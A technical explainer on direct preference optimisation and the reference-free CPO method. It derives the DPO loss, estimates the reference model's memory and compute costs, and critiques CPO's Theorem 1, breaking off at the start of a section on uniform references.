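# Direct preference optimisation without a reference model, and the behaviour-cloning regulariser

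## Preference pairs, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and DPO measures that change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people like, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. DPO replaces both stages with training on a single loss function.

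Several later methods drop the frozen copy. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, CPO, for machine translation. They also added a second term to the loss, a behaviour-cloning regulariser, which trains the model to imitate the better response directly. Whether the regulariser is a good substitute for the frozen copy depends on what the copy does in DPO, which the derivation of the DPO loss shows.

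DPO is still used, but it is no longer the main focus of frontier work. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists open models from 2025 that relied on DPO, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, and says it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### The probability of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response. Seen this way the model is a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions, written $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable weights. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

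$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so extra tokens cannot raise the total, and long responses tend to have very negative log-probabilities whatever their quality.

A preference dataset is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one. The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose". An invented pair illustrates the formulas. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the last column is the frozen copy.

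| Response | Tokens | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, $y_w$ | 20 | −20 | −22 |
| Dispreferred, $y_l$ | 10 | −12 | −11 |

With natural logarithms, log-probabilities of −12 and −20 differ by 8, so the policy is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times more likely to produce the dispreferred response than the preferred one. Much of this gap arises because the preferred response is longer. Its average log-probability per token is higher, at −1 compared with −1.2 for the dispreferred response.

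### Supervised fine-tuning as imitation

Before any comparisons come in, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they collect good responses and train the model to make them more probable. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and target responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

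If the preferred response in the table were the target, its loss would be 20, and each training step would raise the probability of its tokens to reduce that loss.

SFT on demonstrations has an older name in robotics and control, behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning means recording what an expert does in each situation and training a policy by supervised learning to do the same. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, so the two names refer to the same loss.

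Xu and colleagues describe the limits of imitation for translation. A model that learns to match its targets is limited by their quality, and human translations are not always good. In one of the paper's examples, the human translator renders a Chinese sentence about Haitian politics with only the abbreviation "CEP", where GPT-4 gives the full name, Provisional Electoral Council. Better targets would fix that fault. But the NLL contains no bad responses, so it doesn't give the model the direct signal that comparisons provide about which nearly right translations to avoid.

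### KL divergence and its two directions

Both SFT and DPO keep a policy close to some other distribution, and both use the same measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it is an average over responses drawn from $P$, so responses that $P$ never produces do not count, however much probability $Q$ gives them. For a target distribution $P$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, the forward direction is $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ and the reverse direction is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, P)$.

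Suppose the target gives 49% to each of two good responses and 2% to a garbled one. A narrow policy puts 98% on the first good response and 1% on each of the others. A broad policy puts 30% on each good response and 40% on the garbled one. Forward KL is 1.58 for the narrow policy and 0.42 for the broad one, so minimising it favours the broad policy, despite the garbled text. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the narrow policy and 0.90 for the broad one, so minimising it favours the narrow policy. A peak of the distribution is called a mode. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" because it penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the target, while reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it penalises a policy for giving high probability to responses that are unlikely under the target.

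If the policy can match the target exactly, forward and reverse KL both reach zero at the same policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) accordingly describes mode-seeking as useful mainly when the policy cannot match the target, and finds that reverse KL redistributes probability more efficiently. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also reports better results with a reverse penalty, in reinforcement learning on mathematics with a small Qwen3 model. It suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than was useful for the task. That explanation is specific to mathematics and may not apply to open-ended writing.

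SFT minimises the NLL, and therefore also the forward KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the target responses. The two differ only by a constant that does not depend on $\theta$. Forward KL requires only samples from the data, so SFT can run on a fixed dataset. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it directly requires generating text during training, as RLHF does.

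### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number that is higher for better responses. The aim is the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model after SFT and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price. A learned reward is reliable only for text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty does two jobs at once, as an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes plain:

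$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first part, the entropy $H(\pi)$, rewards variety. The second rewards responses that have high probability under the reference model, and it is the only part that contains information about what sensible text looks like.

**The optimal policy.** The KL term is itself an average over $y \sim \pi$, so it can go inside the expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximum into a minimum:

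$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence from $\pi$ to the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. What remains to minimise is a true KL divergence, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence

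$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, however high the reward.

This policy is infeasible to compute directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ responses exactly 20 tokens long.

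**The reward as a log-ratio.** Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by solving the formula for the reward instead. For any policy $\pi$, let $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be its log-ratio to the reference model, which is positive where $\pi$ has made a response more probable. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

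Any reward can therefore be recovered from its optimal policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The logarithm in $h_\pi$ appears because the penalty is a reverse KL divergence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under a forward-KL penalty, which is instead $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is a normalising constant. Solving this for the reward gives an expression with a ratio of probabilities rather than the logarithm of one.

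**From rewards to preferences.** A preference dataset contains verdicts and no rewards, so the derivation needs a rule that connects them. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, makes the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

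Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2.2, it has a 90% chance. When the reward is written in its log-ratio form, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is impractical to compute, appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

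**The loss.** The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is

$$\ell(x,y_w,y_l) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$. The full DPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$, is the average of $\ell$ over the dataset.

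The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. For the pair in the table, the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by 2 since the start of training, from −22 to −20, and that of the dispreferred response has fallen by 1, from −11 to −12. The difference between these changes is 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.3. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.554. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693.

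The reference model gives the dispreferred response about 60,000 times the probability of the preferred one, and the policy still gives it 3,000 times the probability. DPO nevertheless treats the pair as correctly ordered, because its loss depends only on how much this ratio has changed from the reference model to the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that discarding $\beta\log Z(x)$ loses nothing that matters. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If the reference model gives every response some probability, each such family of rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true and that the policy can be any distribution. A real dataset also compares only two responses, or a handful, for each prompt. The loss contains no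 information about the rest of the $10^{94}$ possible responses, so where their probability goes depends on how the network generalises.

### The gradient and the role of β

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a training step moves the weights. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

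The second bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one by equal amounts. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the implicit rewards misrank the pair. For the running pair it is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.43, slightly below the 0.5 that every pair starts with. As the margin widens, the weight shrinks towards zero and other pairs contribute a larger share of the update.

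The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler objective that raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ without this weight. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. Log-probabilities have no lower bound, so an objective that keeps lowering them can keep degrading the model.

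The reference model appears in the gradient only inside the weight, so it affects the size of the update from each pair. It doesn't affect the direction, because it is frozen and its own gradient is zero.

In the optimal policy, the parameter $\beta$ divides the reward, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one lets the reward dominate. For example, suppose two responses have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one has a reward higher by 1. The optimal policy raises the probability of the rarer response to 23% at $\beta = 1$ and to 99.96% at $\beta = 0.1$.

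The same trade-off appears in the loss. If 90% of annotators prefer $y_w$, the best-fitting margin is 2.2, so the gap between the two log-ratios must reach $2.2/\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default, which requires a gap of 22, and $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation, which requires a gap of 4.4. The running pair's gap of 3 is smaller than both.

Most datasets, however, hold only one judgement per pair. The loss on a pair then keeps falling as its margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it, and the learning rate and length of training determine the final policy as much as $\beta$ does. $\beta$ therefore constrains the policy less in DPO than in RLHF. Lambert makes the related point that reinforcement learning applies its penalty to fresh samples from the current policy, and some systems adjust the penalty's strength during training, whereas DPO uses a fixed dataset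 and a $\beta$ chosen in advance.

In the first DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. This let them measure both parts of the RLHF objective, reward and KL divergence. DPO obtained more reward at every level of KL divergence than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

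### Two questions about the reference model

Xu and colleagues removed the reference model because it takes up memory and computing time. The gradient offers some support for the idea that preference training doesn't need one, since the reference model only affects how much weight each pair gets, not the direction of its update.

In the derivation of DPO, only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps the policy close to reasonable text. Even with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss, this constraint is loose, because the margin between the preferred and rejected responses can widen while the preferred response becomes less probable. Rafailov and colleagues also relied on imitation from the beginning. Where no SFT model existed for a dataset, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses before running DPO. CPO moves that imitation into the loss and discards the frozen reference model.

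## What the reference model costs in memory and time

Xu and colleagues introduce CPO by objecting that holding DPO's policy and reference model in memory at once takes "twice the memory capacity", and that running one after the other "doubles the processing time". They report no measurements of either cost in the main text of their paper.

Both claims would be true if the program only ran the two models. But training also requires gradients and optimiser state, which the frozen reference model doesn't need. A rough count of operations and bytes shows how much this reduces the reference model's share of the memory and time.

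### Counting the operations

When a language model processes a token, it uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which turns text into log-probabilities, therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 4, because each layer computes both the gradient of its own weights and the gradient it passes to the layer below, and each of these calculations is about as large as the layer's forward calculation. These counts leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which are a small part of the work unless the text is very long.

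Training the policy takes 6 operations per parameter per token. DPO's forward pass through the reference model raises this to 8, so removing the reference model saves 25% of the computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a preference pair of 1,000 tokens, prompts included, the reference pass takes 14 trillion of the 56 trillion operations. CPO's behaviour-cloning term adds almost no computation, because it uses the log-probability of the preferred response, which is already computed for the contrastive term.

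The saving is often smaller, because many developers use extra computation to reduce memory use. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Instead of storing them all, the software can keep a few and recompute the rest when needed, which adds roughly one more forward pass. The policy then takes 8 operations and DPO takes 10 in total, so dropping the reference model saves 20%. This recomputation, called "gradient checkpointing", is on by default in the DPO code of TRL, a widely used library, according to its current documentation (Hugging Face, *DPO Trainer*).

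### Counting the bytes

Training every weight of a model takes far more memory than storing the model. In a common setup, with mixed 16-bit and 32-bit precision and the Adam optimiser, each parameter needs:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight in 16-bit precision | 2 |
| Gradient in 16-bit precision | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight in 32-bit precision | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
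| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| **Total for the policy** | **16** |
| Frozen reference weight in 16-bit precision | 2 |

Before activations are counted, the reference model raises memory use from 16 bytes per policy parameter to 18, so removing it saves 11%. A policy with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB and its reference model 14 GB. Activations can add a lot when responses are long, which makes the reference model's share of the total even smaller. The reference model's forward pass stores hardly any activations because no backward pass follows.

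Large training runs divide these 16 bytes among several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the calculations. The proportions stay the same if the software also divides the reference model. But if eight GPUs share the policy's 16 bytes and each holds a complete reference model, each GPU stores 2 bytes per parameter for the policy and 2 for the reference model, so the reference model doubles the memory needed for weights and optimiser records.

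*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduces an objective that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, it took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU than an ordinary implementation of DPO.

Both results are close to the counts for full training. The match on run time is partly luck, because the count of operations leaves out the time GPUs spend exchanging data and updating weights. Still, the measured saving of 20% is well short of the 50% that Xu and colleagues' claim implies. Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the reference model's forward passes ran separately from training, but they say this is not standard practice.

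### Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance

The reference model is frozen and the preference dataset is usually fixed, so the reference log-probabilities don't change during training. The DPO loss uses only two numbers per pair from the reference model, which are −22 and −11 for the running pair. A single pass over the dataset before training can compute and store these numbers, which take up about half a megabyte for 60,000 pairs. Training can then run without the reference model in memory.

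Hugging Face offers this as an option in TRL, which is off by default. Several conditions apply:

- The whole dataset must be available before training, so the option does not work with data that the program streams in as it goes.
- The reference model must stay fixed. TRL can also update the reference model periodically by mixing in some of the policy's weights, and the two options are incompatible.
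- The option does not work with the Liger Kernel, a set of optimised GPU routines. Hugging Face credits these routines with cutting memory use by 60%, so giving them up to remove a 2-byte copy may be a bad trade.

Methods that generate new responses during training gain less from storing the reference model's log-probabilities, because each new response needs its own pass through that model.

Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance always saves memory, but it saves time only if training uses each pair more than once. With recomputed activations, $E$ passes over the dataset take $10E$ operations per parameter per token if the reference model runs at every step, and $8E + 2$ if its log-probabilities are stored. The two totals are equal for a single pass, which is how Xu and colleagues trained their translation model. For three passes, TRL's default, they are 30 and 26, so storing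 the log-probabilities saves 13% of the operations. A reference-free objective would take 24.

The advance pass stores no gradients, so it can use larger batches than training does, which may make it faster. Developers also usually train a model several times, trying different learning rates and values of $\beta$. These settings don't affect the reference log-probabilities, so every run can use the same stored numbers. Over ten runs, the reference pass takes a negligible share of the total time.

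Developers who need the reference model during training can also follow Hugging Face's instructions for loading it in 8-bit precision, which reduces its weights from 2 bytes per parameter to about 1. However, rounding error makes its outputs differ slightly from the policy's at the start of training, so the initial margins are slightly different from zero.

### Adapter training and the second copy

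The claim about memory is much closer to the truth for the kind of training that Xu and colleagues used. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) rather than updating all the model's weights. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds corrections to them, each the product of two much smaller matrices. Training changes only these small matrices, which together form an adapter.

Their model had 13 billion parameters and the adapter had 12 million, about 0.1% as many. The frozen weights take 26 GB in 16-bit precision. The adapter needs the full 16 bytes per parameter, but that adds only 0.2 GB. If the software loads a second complete model as the reference, the total before activations nearly doubles, from 26.2 GB to 52.2 GB.

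With frozen layers in the policy, the reference model accounts for a larger share of processing time but still does not double it. The backward pass through a frozen layer only passes the gradient to the layer below, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter instead of 4. Training the policy therefore takes less computation, while the reference pass takes the same amount as before.

| Training setup | Operations for the policy | Operations with a reference pass | Saving from removing the reference pass |
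|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| All weights, activations recomputed | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Adapter only | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| Adapter only, activations recomputed | 6 | 8 | 25% |

Adapters also make the second copy unnecessary. A new LoRA adapter starts with a correction of zero, so the frozen weights underneath it are exactly the starting model. Switching off the adapter therefore turns the policy back into the reference model. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, has a function for this called *disable_adapter*, which disables every adapter in the model during the reference pass and then enables them again. This saves memory but no time, because the reference pass takes as long as before.

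Switching off the adapter gives the right reference model only if the adapter was new when preference training began. Often it was not new, for example when a developer had used LoRA for SFT and wanted to continue with the same adapter. Switching it off would then undo the SFT as well, and DPO would compare the policy with a model that had never learned the task. This issue is relevant to CPO's experiments because Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model whose last stage of fine-tuning used LoRA.

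An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, for TRL 0.7.10, gives three ways to handle this case. The simplest is to load two complete models, which Hugging Face calls "very inefficient". Another is to merge the SFT adapter permanently into the frozen weights and train a new adapter on top. This uses little memory, but adapter training often keeps the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit format, and merging without allowing for the compression lowers performance by 1–2%, according to Hugging Face. The better procedure requires compressing the merged model again.

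The remaining option is to load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other frozen. The program switches between them, so the only extra memory is for the second adapter. A 12-million-parameter adapter in 16-bit precision takes 24 MB, compared with 26 GB for a second model. In the current documentation, the default reference is the model's state before DPO training, which is what the DPO loss requires.

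### Larger savings elsewhere in the training step

If the reference pass is a fifth to a third of the computation, most of the cost lies in training the policy. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, a study from October 2026, looked for savings there. They kept the reference model and randomly left out other parts of each training step. They used a version of DPO that averages the log-ratio over a response's tokens, and tested three kinds of omission:

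- **Positions:** the model reads the whole response, but the loss uses only a random 60% of its tokens.
- **Sequences:** the program cuts each response short at a random point in its second half.
- **Branches:** the program runs both responses forwards but computes gradients for only one of them, which it picks at random. It doubles that gradient, so that the average over many steps equals the full DPO gradient.

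In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using about 36,000 preference pairs and eight Ascend 910B accelerators. They trained with each of the eight combinations of the three omissions, including the one with no omissions.

The largest memory saving in the position experiments came from a change that did not affect the loss. At every position, a language model's last layer produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. DPO needs these scores only for the responses, but the baseline program also computed them for the prompt and for the padding that makes sequences equally long. Skipping those positions cut peak memory on each accelerator from 23,627 MB to 14,722 MB. This saving of 8,905 MB is more than the 8,000 MB or so that a second copy of the model would occupy in 16-bit precision.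 Also leaving out 40% of the response tokens, which does change the loss, saved only another 642 MB.

This saving is larger than many users would see, because the baseline processed the preferred and dispreferred responses together in one batch. That was about 5% faster than processing them separately but used more memory. With separate processing, the baseline peaked at 18,571 MB, so the saving was nearly 3,850 MB.

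Branch pruning saved the most time. Training steps ran 1.426 times as fast as the baseline, so each took 30% less time. A full training run on Qwen3-4B fell from 188 minutes to 128, and one on Mistral-7B from 211 to 142. Based on the operation count for adapter training with recomputation, branch pruning should save 25%, the same as removing the reference pass. Such counts are only a rough guide. Cutting responses short reduced the tokens processed by 11% but the time per step by only 2%, a discrepancy Wu and colleagues could not explain.

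With branch pruning, average accuracy on seven benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge, fell by 0.25 and 0.45 percentage points in two pairs of runs on Qwen3-4B and by 0.31 points in one pair on Mistral-7B. Another language model graded the trained models' open-ended answers, and the average grade rose slightly in all three comparisons. Three pairs of runs are too few to show whether differences this small are real, although accuracy fell each time. The pruned gradient is correct on average but noisier than the full one, so some drop in accuracy would not be surprising.

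Wu and colleagues ran the reference model at every step in all their experiments, so they did not measure how much memory and time it adds. Meng and colleagues' figures remain the best direct evidence. Based on those figures and the counts, the reference model accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time and a tenth of the memory when all weights are trainable. It doubles the memory for weights only when a program loads a second full model, which is usually avoidable. Compared with a well-implemented version of DPO, CPO therefore mainly saves one forward pass per response. That saving is worthwhile if the resulting model is just as good, but too small to justify a worse one.

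## Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution

CPO removes the reference model by a substitution. Xu and colleagues start from the DPO loss and replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every response the same probability. Both log-ratios then contain the same constant, and it cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{U(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{U(y_l\mid x)} = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

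What remains is CPO's contrastive term, which needs only the policy. If $d_\theta$ stands for the difference on the right-hand side, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,d_\theta)\big].$$

The full CPO loss also includes the behaviour-cloning term. For the running pair, the policy's log-probabilities are −20 and −12, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is −0.8 and the contrastive loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.8)$, about 1.171.

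A uniform distribution over responses needs a finite set of them, such as every token sequence up to some maximum length. It differs from a model that picks each token uniformly at random, which gives longer responses much lower probability. If that model were the reference, the constants would not cancel for responses of different lengths. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra token would add about 10.8 to a response's log-ratio, and the running pair's margin would be about +10 instead of −0.8. CPO's formula gives long and short responses the same reference probability, so it does not correct for the low log-probabilities of long responses.

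### Why DPO and CPO disagree about a pair

For the same policy, the running pair has a margin of +0.3 under DPO and −0.8 under CPO. The difference of 1.1 comes from the reference model, which assigns the dispreferred response a log-probability 11 higher than the preferred one. The policy reduces this gap to 8. DPO measures the reduction of 3, while CPO measures only the remaining gap.

The DPO and CPO updates for the pair differ only in weight, which is 0.43 for DPO and 0.69 for CPO. If training continued until the policy gave both responses equal probability, DPO's weight would fall to 0.25 and CPO's to 0.5.

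In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat DPO's smaller weight as a fault, which they call "premature satisfaction". They argue that DPO shouldn't reduce a pair's weight while the policy still prefers the worse response, because only the policy generates text after training. The problem isn't confined to poor reference models. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses scored by GPT-4, even a reference model already trained with SimPO ranked about 45% of pairs in the wrong order.

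The argument is weaker when responses differ in length. A language model generates one token at a time, without any comparison between finished responses. In the running pair, the preferred response has the lower total log-probability mainly because it is longer. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which are also lower for long responses, and this cancels much of the effect of length. CPO doesn't subtract them, so part of the extra weight it puts on this pair goes towards overcoming the difference in length.

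### The upper bound in Theorem 1

Xu and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem. It states that, for a particular choice of reference, the DPO loss plus a constant is never larger than CPO's contrastive term. Minimising the contrastive term would then push down a ceiling on a DPO loss. The proof has three premises:

1. The reference is an ideal policy $\pi_w$ that matches the distribution of preferred responses. In ordinary DPO it would be the SFT checkpoint.
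2. This policy gives the preferred response in every pair a probability of 1.
3. It gives the dispreferred response a probability between 0 and 1.

Let $m$ be CPO's margin for a pair, and let $s = \pi_w(y_l\mid x)^\beta$. Because $\pi_w(y_w\mid x) = 1$, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{e^{-m}}{s}\Big) = \log\big(s + e^{-m}\big) - \log s.$$

The constant $C$ in the theorem is the average of $\log s$ over the dataset. Adding it cancels the last term and leaves $\log(s + e^{-m})$. Since $s$ is at most 1, this is at most $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is the contrastive loss.

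The algebra is right, but the constant $C$ cannot be finite under these premises. Probabilities over responses sum to 1, so if the preferred response has all of the probability, every other response has none. Then $s = 0$ and $C$ is minus infinity. The DPO loss is plus infinity for every policy, so adding the two gives an undefined result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO has the same weakness in general, because its implicit reward is undefined wherever the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small.

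Xu and colleagues concede that the ideal policy is "unknown and unattainable" but consider this harmless because the policy drops out of the final loss. However, the constant still depends on the policy.

Letting $s$ approach zero, instead of setting it to zero, gives a finite result. As $\log(s + e^{-m})$ approaches $-m$, the theorem reduces to $-m \le \log(1+e^{-m})$. This holds for the running pair, where the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.171. But minimising $-m$ is unlikelihood training, the unweighted objective that ruined Rafailov and colleagues' summaries, so an upper bound on it is a poor argument for CPO.

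### A version of the bound with a finite constant

An ordinary reference model gives some probability to both responses, and the argument can start from there. Let

$$a = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

which is positive when the reference model favours the preferred response. The DPO loss on the pair is $\log(1 + e^{a-m})$. Subtracting $a$ gives

$$\log\big(1+e^{a-m}\big) - a = \log\big(e^{-a} + e^{-m}\big) \;\le\; \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big) \quad\text{exactly when } a \ge 0.$$

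If $a$ is at least 0 on every pair, the theorem holds with the finite constant $-\mathbb{E}[a]$, even if the reference isn't ideal.

The running pair fails the condition. Here $a = 0.1 \times (-22 + 11) = -1.1$, so the left side is $0.554 + 1.1 = 1.654$, which is larger than the contrastive loss of 1.171. Such pairs are common. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, after SFT, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback pairs.

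Subtracting a different constant, $a$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, gives an inequality that holds for every pair, including these. For the running pair, the inequality is that 0.554 is at most 1.171. However, this version holds for any reference model that gives both responses some probability, even one with random preferences, because the DPO and CPO losses on a pair never differ by more than the absolute value of $a$. A large enough constant can always place one loss above the other, so the inequality is little evidence about whether the uniform distribution is a good choice.

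A bound also doesn't give the two losses the same best policy. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer $y_w$ in the running pair. Both losses are lowest at a margin of 2.2, but they define the margin differently. CPO's best policy makes $y_w$ about 3.5 billion times as likely as the other response. DPO's margin is measured relative to the reference model, which favours the other response, so its best policy makes $y_w$ about 58,000 times as likely.

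This disagreement disappears when each pair has only one verdict, because neither loss then has a finite best margin. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the policies that minimise the DPO loss in this case don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference model therefore affects the result only by changing the weight of each pair before training stops.

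Hu and colleagues also prove that limits on training, such as early stopping, can break DPO's equivalence with RLHF. In a small simulation with three possible responses, they added a penalty on the size of the policy, and the DPO and RLHF solutions diverged as the penalty grew. These results weaken the theoretical case for keeping a reference model, since the protection it offers depends on conditions that ordinary preference datasets and training runs don't meet. CPO also starts from an SFT checkpoint, so a short run with small steps keeps its policy fairly close to that checkpoint even without a reference model.

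### A uniform reference as a reward for variety

CPO's contrastive term has a better derivation than Theorem 1. It begins with the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which rewards entropy and also favours responses that the reference model finds likely. With a uniform reference and $N$ possible responses, the second part is the same for every response, and only the entropy $H(\pi)$ still depends on the policy:

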